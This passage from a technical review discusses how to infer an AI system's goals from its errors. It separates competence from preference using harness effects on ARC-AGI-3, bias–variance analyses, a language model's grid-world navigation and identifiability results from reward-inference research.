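A system's competence also depends on its harness (or scaffold), the software that controls a model's inputs, tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, and its scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

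The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra's score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, but never fell below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

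OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gap, seen two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, so it appeared unable to learn. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

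In goal attribution, β therefore describes a model and its harness together. An observer who saw only the 17.5% score might conclude that Astra wasn't trying to win, even though it could play almost perfectly with a better memory. However, ARC-AGI-3 is not ideal for testing a single β, because players have to discover each game's goal for themselves. Nobody tells the models how the scoring works either, so a model that wastes moves may not know that the number of moves affects its score.

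Changing the harness often matters less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same coding benchmark with two harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks varied by up to 0.267 across four harnesses, but this is weak evidence because random variation between runs was about half as large. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had only a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 32% for the task. A plausible explanation is that all three coding harnesses gave the models what they needed, while the ARC-AGI-3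 harness removed memory that the models relied on.

The 32% for tasks does not by itself count against a single β per system, because some tasks are harder for every model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates this shared difficulty from the unevenness of particular models. It models the log odds of success as a sum of terms for the model, the task, the harness and each pair of these. The model-by-task term measures how far a model's result on a task differs from what the model's general level and the task's general difficulty would predict. This is a version of the one-against-many test for many tasks. The model-by-harness term measures the same kind of difference for harnesses.

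Across nine benchmarks, agreement between harnesses on model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hardy and colleagues note that here too, estimates can be unstable when success rates are near 0% or 100%, so they use prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards the middle.

### Where jagged competence comes from

One explanation is that training teaches a system only the parts of a skill that its task rewards. Tsiokos examined this in the small networks described earlier. In his artificial game, each board has five slots, each containing a total, and only the first slot's total affects what happens next. That total makes the board low, neutral or high, and the networks had to use this category and those of earlier boards to predict the next one.

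He then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the totals from the networks' internal states. Training the networks raised the classifier's accuracy on the first slot's total, the one they needed, from 26–37% to 97–98%. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%.

The mistakes were also concentrated near the cutoffs between categories. In a later version of the experiment, three networks misclassified 473 boards, and 433 of these were among the 4% of all boards whose totals lay closest to a cutoff. If large systems behave this way, even a separate β for each task would average over a small region where the system often fails and a large region where it is nearly perfect.

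Tsiokos trained networks to calculate the totals as a separate output. Connecting that output to the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, but some failures remained even when he supplied the exact totals.

This evidence is suggestive and comes from a very simple setting. The study is a single-author preprint motivated by the author's own "Six Birds Theory", which he declares as a competing interest. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and he trained three for each condition. Many failures on long sequences remain unexplained.

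### Whether jaggedness is temporary

Jaggedness may disappear as AI improves. Morris and colleagues expect it to last, but they also describe the opposing view that it is limited to one stage on the way to general intelligence, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at. The fall in their index from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro fits this view, although it is based on two tasks. Astra's near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter also fit it.

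But improvement doesn't always make a system more even. Faghih and colleagues found that turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3 models changed their average accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 3 points. For 25% of the questions, the models answered correctly under more wordings than before, and for 32% they did so under fewer.

Unevenness can also reappear when the tasks get harder. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 correctly answered more than 99% of Jiang and Zhai's front/behind problems with up to 1,024 names, so its accuracy was almost the same on the original and equivalent forms. On a separate set with 2,048 names, it got 94% right in the original form and 65% in the equivalent one. The longer problems also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause. An observer who had tested GPT-5.4 only on the shorter problems would have had no reason to doubt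 that one β was enough.

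## Finding out whether the errors are noise

The parameter β describes only one kind of mistake, the random slip. For any positive β, the Boltzmann model predicts that the system will choose the best option most often, make worse mistakes less often, and make equally bad mistakes equally often. If one β does not fit, we can estimate a separate one for each domain or even each input, but this changes only how often the slips happen.

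An estimator can fit a β to any kind of error. The invented system got 12 of 20 choices right in domain B, which gives a β of about 0.4 whether it errs at random or gets the same eight choices wrong every time. The observer therefore needs to know what kind of errors these are before estimating anything.

### Three patterns of error

The simplest check is to repeat the choices. Suppose we give the system each of the 20 choices in B ten times. If it makes errors at random at a constant rate, it will get each choice right about six times in ten, and the chance of it getting a given choice wrong all ten times is about 1 in 10,000.

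If a system's errors are random, it usually makes more of them on harder inputs, but the right option is still its most common answer. Its error rate stays the same under changes that don't affect difficulty, such as mirroring a picture.

Suppose the system gets 12 of the choices right every time and the other eight wrong every time. The average is still 60%, but the errors are systematic, so we can ask what the eight wrong answers have in common. Perhaps the wrong option always comes first in the list. We can test this by moving that option further down. If the system then picks whichever option is now first, its errors depend on the order of the options and are not noise.

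A system also fails consistently when it never considers the right option. In the eight failed choices, that option might be on a second page that the system never opens. Its choices among the options it has seen would look sensible, and it would start choosing correctly as soon as someone showed it the second page.

Consistent failure does not by itself reveal a goal, because the system may misjudge those eight choices, have a different goal, or be indifferent and settle ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first option. Repeating the same input can also make arbitrary errors look systematic, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat any mistake. It is safer to also vary irrelevant details, as the rewording experiments did.

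### A language model in a grid world

Random and systematic errors can occur in the same system on nearly the same task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a text grid of walls and open squares to reach a goal square. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. The researchers instructed it to use as few steps as possible.

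The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from open floor to mazes without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They used a search algorithm to find the best moves and ended any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. They set the model's reasoning effort to low because otherwise it did not finish reasoning on large, dense grids.

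The model made more errors on harder grids. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in the mazes. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is optimal. If the other three are equally bad, 67% corresponds to a β of about 1.8.

Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or success across 300 pairs of grids. This is consistent with random error that depends on difficulty, but comparing averages can miss some biases. For example, a habit of moving right would help on some grids and hurt on others. If the starts and goals are placed randomly, mirroring swaps the two groups and leaves the average unchanged.

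Arghal and colleagues found a clearer bias when they added objects. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the task easier and the key useless. The share of optimal moves fell slightly, to 97.2%. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

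The 75% is less conclusive than it looks. It comes from about 100 runs in which nearly all moves were optimal, so it is probably based on a few dozen wrong moves. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because in some layouts half of the available wrong moves might lead towards the key anyway.

In another kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, which would be very unlikely if it chose between the routes at random. However, it may have favoured that route for a reason other than the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key, but they compared success, accuracy and the overlap between paths, not how often the model took each route. The model succeeded in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

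### Whether the model wants the key

To see what inverse planning would conclude, suppose that picking up the useless key always costs a detour of two extra steps, and that the model decides once per run whether to make it. If the key is worth k steps to the model, the detour has a net cost of 2 − k, so

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (2 − k)))

Setting this to 17% gives β × (2 − k) = 1.59. An observer who assumes β = 4 will conclude that k is 1.6, which makes the key seem worth almost the whole detour. The key would seem worthless only if β were about 0.8. But if only one of four possible moves is right and each wrong move adds two steps, a system with β = 0.8 would choose correctly only 62% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 97%. An observer who assumes a single β will therefore conclude that the model mainly wants to reach the goal but also wants the key.

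The observer could instead give the model a low β near the key. That would explain the detours as slips, but equally bad slips should then be about equally common in every direction. If the 75% figure clearly differs from a proper baseline, a lower β cannot explain it.

A slight preference for keys may predict the model's behaviour well in similar grids, but it is premature to conclude that the model has keys as a goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has seen so many games in training, and that this association sometimes overrides the task in the prompt. The prompt itself may also be a cause. It explained at length how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model might therefore have fetched the key without checking whether there was a door.

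A clear statement that keys are useless on this grid would help distinguish these explanations. If collecting keys is one of the model's goals, it should keep collecting them. If misleading instructions caused the behavior, the statement should remove most of the effect. Describing the same symbol as a stone would show how much of the effect depends on the word "key".

### Reading the model's map

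A move that is wrong on the real grid can be right on the grid as the model represents it. To look for such errors, Arghal and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). One probe took a square's coordinates and the activations from just before the model began to reason, and predicted what the square contained. Applying the probe to every square produced a map of the grid.

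The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its maps placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but were much less accurate about walls. A simpler linear probe did far worse, identifying 39% of squares correctly on 11×11 grids, compared with 76% for the first probe.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This share ranged from 37% in the mazes to 88% on grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

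This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. There are only four moves, and often more than one is good, so even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right. Conversely, 61–87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so the model evidently had better information than the probe extracted.

When the decoded maps could include several possible positions for the model and the goal, they fit the model's moves better than the real grid did. But extra positions also give more moves a chance to count as right.

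The activations also held some information about the model's plans. A second decoder, using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were less useful for predicting the next move but more useful for predicting sequences of five or more moves, although the decoder got all five right only 7% of the time.

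None of this shows that the model uses the information where the probes found it. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts, but it always changed when they replaced the activations in every layer.

In inverse planning, the likelihood of a move depends on what the agent believes as well as what it wants. If the agent is wrong about the goal's location by one square, it will repeat the same mistake for as long as it holds that belief, and treating these mistakes as random slips will count them as evidence against the true goal. Probes can supply evidence about such beliefs, but Arghal and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary grids without keys, so these probes cannot explain why the agent is drawn to the key.

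### Splitting error into bias and variance

Repeated runs are useful even when there is no suspicious object to move or remove. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used them to ask whether AI systems fail by doing the same wrong thing each time or by being inconsistent. In most of their experiments they gave a model each question at least 30 times. On multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into two parts:

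error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake.

One version of the split uses squared distances. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The error is then the squared distance from the correct list. For a choice between two options with success rate p, averaging over many answers gives

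error = 2(1 − p)

bias² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

so the error-incoherence is simply p. If the invented system gets every choice in B right 60% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.6. If it always gets the same 12 right and the same eight wrong, there is no variance and the figure is 0. The split therefore distinguishes two records with the same average.

In this version, though, bias can come from random errors as well as systematic ones. A coin-flipper has an error-incoherence of 0.5 because its average answer lies halfway between the options, and the distance from that average to the correct answer counts as bias.

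Hägele and colleagues calculated another version that is closer to what an observer needs. It sets bias to 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and to 0 if it is right. Any positive β makes the right answer the most common one, so β can describe scatter around that answer but cannot produce this kind of bias. Their main results use a third version, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They report the same broad pattern in all three versions.

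Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so a link between reasoning length and error-incoherence could be due to difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the longer one.

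Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent as smaller ones or slightly more so, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. Bias and variance both fell with network size, but bias fell faster.

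Letting the models reason more reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With o4-mini, averaging over E answers cut the variance by about a factor of E and left the bias unchanged.

An observer can test whether errors are noise by averaging over repeated runs. If the invented system's errors in B are slips with β = 0.5, the majority answer over 101 runs will be right more than 99% of the time on any choice. If the system always fails at the same eight choices, the majority answer will be wrong on those eight however many runs we add.

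### Criticism of the bias–variance study

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures on harder tasks become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They argued that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several readers thought the experiments did not support this.

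The objection most relevant to goal attribution comes from the blogger RobertM's *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026). He pointed out that a system can be biased because it lacks an ability rather than because of what it tends to pursue. The smallest networks in the optimisation experiment were badly biased, but nobody would conclude that they had the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the Hot Mess paper, replied that the distinction confused him and asked whether RobertM meant "intention".

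RobertM is right that the split cannot distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that has learned another goal. The paper further divides bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. But both kinds of model depart from the training objective, so both fall into the first gap.

RobertM also objected that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, but argued that the first model would be safer than a biased one because any unintended goals it pursued would change from one run to the next.

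A commenter pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably, and an observer who treated that variation as error would underestimate the player's competence.

RobertM also disputed the claims about model size, arguing that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, but described the relationship as complex and apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post. He and his co-authors revised the post to make clear that they measure the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls this measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", the term used in the conference abstract.

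Even the finding about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look justified than a short one. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

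*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test to help separate three causes of error. A model may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The test first repeats the important information just before the decision, then gives the model an explicit chance to ask for more. Failures that persist after both steps would suggest a problem with the model's values, although a model might also understand the situation but lack the skill to act on it. The post reports no results, but the test is useful for goal attribution because it changes what the model knows without changing its goals.

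### A short-sighted agent mistaken for a noisy one

Well before the work on language models, simulations had shown how much harm the wrong kind of error model can do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built artificial agents with known goals and known biases. Some agents were too optimistic and others cared only about the near future. The researchers used Bayes' rule to infer each agent's reward from its behaviour, assuming either the correct model of its bias or the Boltzmann model with β = 10.

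The Boltzmann model did far worse. In some cases the observer assigned less probability to the true reward after watching the agent than before, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

In one of their examples, an agent in a small grid world can walk to a nearby reward or a larger one further away. It plans only four steps ahead, too few to reach the larger reward, so it takes the nearby one. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the agent compared both, and concludes that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to it. The agent will make the same choice every time, so further observations only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

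A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one who assumed random noise. For short-sighted agents, even assuming a somewhat different form of short-sightedness helped.

With the right model, an observer can learn from systematic errors. In a driving simulation, the observer had to infer which of four rewards a driver had. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough, and otherwise merged normally. The observer then typically assigned about 50% probability to the true reward, compared with 25% for a guess. These results all come from simulations with known biases, and an observer of a real AI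 system would first have to find out which bias it has.

### Options the agent never had

The Boltzmann formula compares the option an agent chose with every other option it had, so the observer has to decide which options those were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of someone who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

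Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred the person's reward while assuming a different set. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by being wrong about the set.

The median regret was zero in every condition, so the mistake often did no harm. The robot's assumptions mattered most when the best route was one that only the robot thought possible, the person had routes that the robot did not know about, and the two sets of routes still overlapped. The mean regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set also included all of the person's routes. Most of the 2.06 came from a few very bad cases, with regret of up to 24.7.

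In the worst cases, the person took the best route available to them, but it was the worst of the routes the robot considered. The robot then inferred the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest including too many options rather than too few, because a larger set makes the observer more likely to see that the agent avoided something worse.

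In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one wrong assumption made the robot's inferences poor, with a regret of 0.67.

The same mistake could reverse the conclusion about the invented system. At β = 4, the observer was almost certain that the system did not care about B, because each of the eight failures divided the odds on H1 by about 28. Suppose the system never saw the right option in those eight choices. It then had only one option and would have taken it whatever its goal, so the failures are not evidence about its goal. The twelve successes alone, at β = 4, give odds of about 3,300 to 1 that the system does want success in B.

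An observer needs independent evidence that the system was unaware of an option, since that could explain almost any failure. The observer might see in a log that the system never opened the second page, or might find that it chooses correctly when shown both options.

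## Choosing how finely competence may vary

An observer who has found that one β does not fit must decide whether to use one per agent, one per domain, one per input, or a β that changes over time. If the model has too few values of β, the observer mistakes an agent's inability to achieve something for not caring about it. But a model with too many can fit almost any behaviour whatever the goal, so the behaviour is no longer evidence about the goal.

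### One β, two or forty

Both problems show up in the invented system's forty choices. We can add a third hypothesis, H3, under which the system wants to succeed in A but fail in B, where the wrong option is worth 1 more to it than the right one. The table gives the log-likelihood of the record under each hypothesis, using the best-fitting non-negative β values.

| Unit | Number of β values | H1: wants success in B | H2: indifferent to B | H3: wants failure in B |
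|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | −20.0 | −13.9 | −24.4 |
| Domain | 2 | −13.5 | −13.9 | −13.9 |
| Input | 40 | −5.5 | −13.9 | −8.3 |

With a single β, indifference is favored by about 470 to 1, as before. With one β per domain, all three hypotheses fit about equally well. With one β per choice, every choice that suits the assumed goal gets a huge β and a probability near 1, while every other choice gets β = 0 and a probability of one half. Wanting success in B is then favored over indifference by 4,096 to 1, but wanting failure is also favored over indifference, by 256 to 1. If β could be negative, meaning that the agent tends to pick the worse option, both H1 and H3 would fit any record perfectly.

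Averaging over the possible values of each β, instead of picking the best one, removes this advantage. If every success rate from 50% to 100% is equally likely beforehand for each choice, the average is 75%, so the model makes the same predictions for these forty choices as a single β of 1.1. Using forty separate values therefore helps only if the observer can predict which choices are hard.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using such outside information when a system learns from people's preferences. The method adjusts β so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less.

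### Why choices reveal only a product

Suppose the right option in domain d is worth c more to the system than the wrong one, and the system's competence there is β. Then

P(right option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × c))

Only the product β × c appears in this formula, so multiplying β by any positive number k and dividing c by k leaves the likelihood of every possible record unchanged. More data will make the estimate of the product, which is the log odds of success, more precise, but can never determine β and c separately.

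For example, a product of 0.5 in B could also come from a system with β = 0.1 that assigns success a value of 5. Such a system values success in B highly but is very bad at achieving it.

When an agent has one β, there is only one k, which rescales the values in every domain together and leaves their ratios unchanged. When β can vary freely by domain, each domain has its own k. The observer must then estimate two unknowns per domain from one success rate, so the ratio between the system's values for A and B could be anything. Separate β values can remove the eightfold distortion only if the observer gets them from other evidence.

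As long as β is positive, the choices still show which option the system prefers. Enough data could therefore rule out complete indifference to B, but not a very slight preference.

Developers who train models on people's preferences often tune both the scale of the learned reward and the strength of a penalty for diverging from the original model. Pitis notes that tuning them separately is redundant, because only their ratio matters.

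Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the same problem in people's comparisons of AI outputs, where β is the attention a person gives to each pair. People may choose two answers about equally often because the answers are similar in value, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Xing proves that an observer cannot generally separate value, attention and default habits, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, from the choices alone. An observer also needs more choices to learn which of two answers is better when attention is low. The number needed is proportional to 1/(β² × c²), so halving β quadruples it.

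Ignoring differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, people compare three answers in pairs, and the majority picks the better one each time. But they are ten times as attentive when comparing the second-best answer with the worst as when comparing the best with the worst. The usual model, which gives each answer one score and assumes a constant β, then ranks the second-best answer first. The earlier theorem about optimal policies does not prevent this, because it assumes the observer can infer values separately in each state. Here, three scores must explain all three comparisons.

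Repeated comparisons of the same three items can also test whether β is constant. If it is, and there are no default habits, the log odds of choosing the best item over the second-best plus the log odds of choosing the second-best over the worst must equal the log odds of choosing the best over the worst. Xing reports that people's votes on pairs of language models in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, break this rule by more than sampling noise would explain. Such a result counts against a constant β but does not show what the separate values are.

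Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) give a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because an agent that tries to maximise a reward behaves identically to one that tries to minimise the negative of that reward, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Another very simple description is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observing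 behaviour.

### Evidence and assumptions that separate competence from preference

One way to separate them is to watch several agents that share a goal. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do this for people paid to compare items. The underlying rewards are the same for every worker, but each worker has their own β between −1 and 1. An ideal worker has a β of 1, one who answers at random has 0, and an adversary has −1. Multiplying all the rewards by a number and dividing every β by it leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so they fix the scale by giving the rewards an average of 0 and a standard size. They report that their method outperforms earlier ones and copes well with many random or adversarial workers. Because β can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every β would fit equally well, so an observer must also assume something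 about which workers are honest.

This works because each worker has the same β for every item. If competence can vary freely by agent and domain, a shared goal is not enough to separate competence from value. We could multiply every agent's β in domain B by k and divide the value of success in B by k without changing any of the probabilities. If five systems with the same goal all get 60% in B, they may all find it hard or all care little about it.

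A known ceiling on competence would help. Suppose no system's β exceeds 4, and one of the five has a product of 4 in B. Success in B must then have a value of at least 1 under the shared goal, so another system with a product of 0.5 must have a β of at most 0.5.

An observer may instead know that the system has the same goal across the domains. If the system is trying to maximise a total score that counts each right answer equally, success is worth the same in A and B, so any difference in log odds must come from competence. But this assumes that the system cares about the total score, which may be part of what the observer wants to find out.

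We could also offer the system something of known value. If we attach a bonus worth 1 to the wrong option in B, the log odds of success become β × (c − 1). If β is 0.5 and c is 1, the system now chooses at random. If β is 4 and c is 0.125, it picks the right option only 3% of the time. Subtracting the new log odds from the old ones gives β. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a similar idea to learn both how good an answer is and how much judgements of it vary. The paper proves that two fixed reference points can determine both, which comparisons between answers cannot do.

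Using a bonus this way has a serious weakness, because it relies on the system weighing the bonus as unreliably as it judges the options. A system that strongly wants to succeed but cannot tell which option is right may still easily read a label that offers a bonus. It will sensibly take the bonus, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it cares little about success.

The observer can also measure β separately, on tasks in the same domain whose goal is undisputed, and divide the product by it. Crowdsourcing platforms do something similar when they test workers on questions with known answers, and subtasks can serve as these test questions for AI systems. But a measured β helps only if the system's errors resemble Boltzmann noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β failed for some strongly short-sighted or over-optimistic simulated agents because every candidate reward explained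 the behaviour about equally well.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one β for all domains and a separate β for each. The observer estimates each domain separately, then moves each estimate towards a common mean, by more where the data are weaker:

pooled estimate = w × (domain's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (common mean)

w = (spread between domains)² / ((spread between domains)² + (standard error)²)

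Suppose we know that the invented system wants success in both domains, and that its β values in other domains have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With one imaginary success and one failure added to each domain, the separate estimates are 3.0 in A and 0.37 in B, with standard errors of about 1.0 and 0.43. Pooling changes them to 2.5 and 0.63. The estimate for A moves further because a perfect score gives little information about how large β is.

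When the goal is in dispute, pooling gives an answer, but that answer depends on the observer's assumptions. Suppose the observer knows that the product is eight times as large in A as in B, and assumes that the logarithms of competence and caring each vary between domains following a bell curve. The share of the gap that the model attributes to competence is then

(spread of log competence)² / ((spread of log competence)² + (spread of log caring)²)

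If log competence and log caring have equal spreads, the model will estimate that the system is 2.8 times as competent in A as in B and cares 2.8 times as much about A. If log competence has twice the spread of log caring, the estimates are 5.3 times for competence and 1.5 times for caring. Observing more choices in A and B will not change this split, so the observer needs other evidence for the spreads, such as tests of competence in many other domains. Shejole and colleagues also assume that competence follows a bell curve, but mainly to keep their calculations stable.

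### A β for every state

In Lerner's model, where β depends on the state, an agent's goal gives each state a cost, and the probability of taking a path is

P(path) = exp(−sum over states s on the path of β(s) × cost(s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. Both β(s) and cost(s) are weighted sums of the same features of the state, such as its distance from a wall, but with different weights.

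Lerner states that with only one agent the parameters are redundant, since there is no way to tell which set of weights is the costs and which is competence. Swapping the two sets leaves the formula unchanged. He therefore assumes several people who share one cost function but differ in competence. This can help if the features overlap between states, because the weights that stay the same for everyone must be the costs. But if each domain has its own feature, multiplying everyone's competence in a domain by a constant and dividing the shared cost by the same constant still leaves the result unchanged, however many people there are.

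The formula can also make the agent act as if it preferred places where it is incompetent. If two paths each have a cost of 1, but β is 4 along one and 0.5 along the other, the formula predicts that the agent will take the low-β path 97% of the time. A model that applies β to each decision, as in the forty choices, does not have this problem.

Lerner planned to learn people's competence from some tasks, then use it to infer their goals from the beginnings of new paths. This would have directly tested whether a varying β improves goal inference, but he did not complete the experiments. He reports only that an informal trial in a grid world recovered the parameters of agents built to follow the model, so he proposes the method without showing that it works.

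### Experiments with uneven demonstrators

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. Its method, ILEED, learns to act by watching several demonstrators of unknown skill. It learns a policy rather than a goal, but, much like goal inference, it has to separate competence from intended behaviour.

For discrete actions, ILEED assumes that a demonstrator follows the best policy with some probability and otherwise acts at random. This probability, the demonstrator's expertise, can depend on the state. ILEED describes each state by the skills it requires and each demonstrator by their level in each skill, and learns both descriptions together with the policy.

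Varying expertise by state did not help in three of the four experiments:

- In the first, simulated demonstrators moved around small grid worlds.
- In the second, people controlled a robot arm that had to place a square nut on a rod. ILEED scored 66.4 on average, compared with 61.6 for the strongest method that ignored expertise.
- In the third, ILEED watched chess endgames and correctly ranked five groups of players by strength.

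The first result was expected, because the simulated demonstrators were equally skilled in every state. The other two are more informative, because real people's skill probably did vary from state to state. Those two results suggest that one level of expertise per person can be enough within a single task.

The fourth experiment combined three grid-world tasks: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava and walking to a square. Each of the three demonstrators was an expert at one task. On the other two they followed the expert policy only some of the time and otherwise acted at random. Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED without state-dependent expertise, and with it but without knowing which demonstrator had produced each action. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better. The percentages are how often the demonstrators followed the expert policy outside their own task:

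| Who or what acted | 1% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ILEED | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ILEED with one level per demonstrator | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| ILEED varying by state, identities hidden | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Plain imitation | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best demonstrator | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

When the demonstrators were very uneven, ILEED needed both state-dependent expertise and the demonstrators' identities. Letting expertise vary by state without the identities did no better than plain imitation, which is consistent with Lerner's point about having only one agent. When all the demonstrators were competent at everything, the four learning methods did about equally well.

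The design favoured ILEED because every task had an expert to learn from. An observer of a single AI system has no such expert, and if all available systems are weak in B, watching more of them may not help. Beliaev and colleagues say they have not checked how closely the estimated expertise matches the true values when expertise varies by state.

A demonstrator's policy can provably be distinguished from its expertise under certain conditions, assuming the skills each state requires are already known. If expertise can be adjusted independently in every state, a wrong policy combined with lower expertise may explain the data as well as the right policy does. If states share skills in the right way, changing the demonstrator's expertise in one state also changes it in others, and the wrong policy no longer fits the data.

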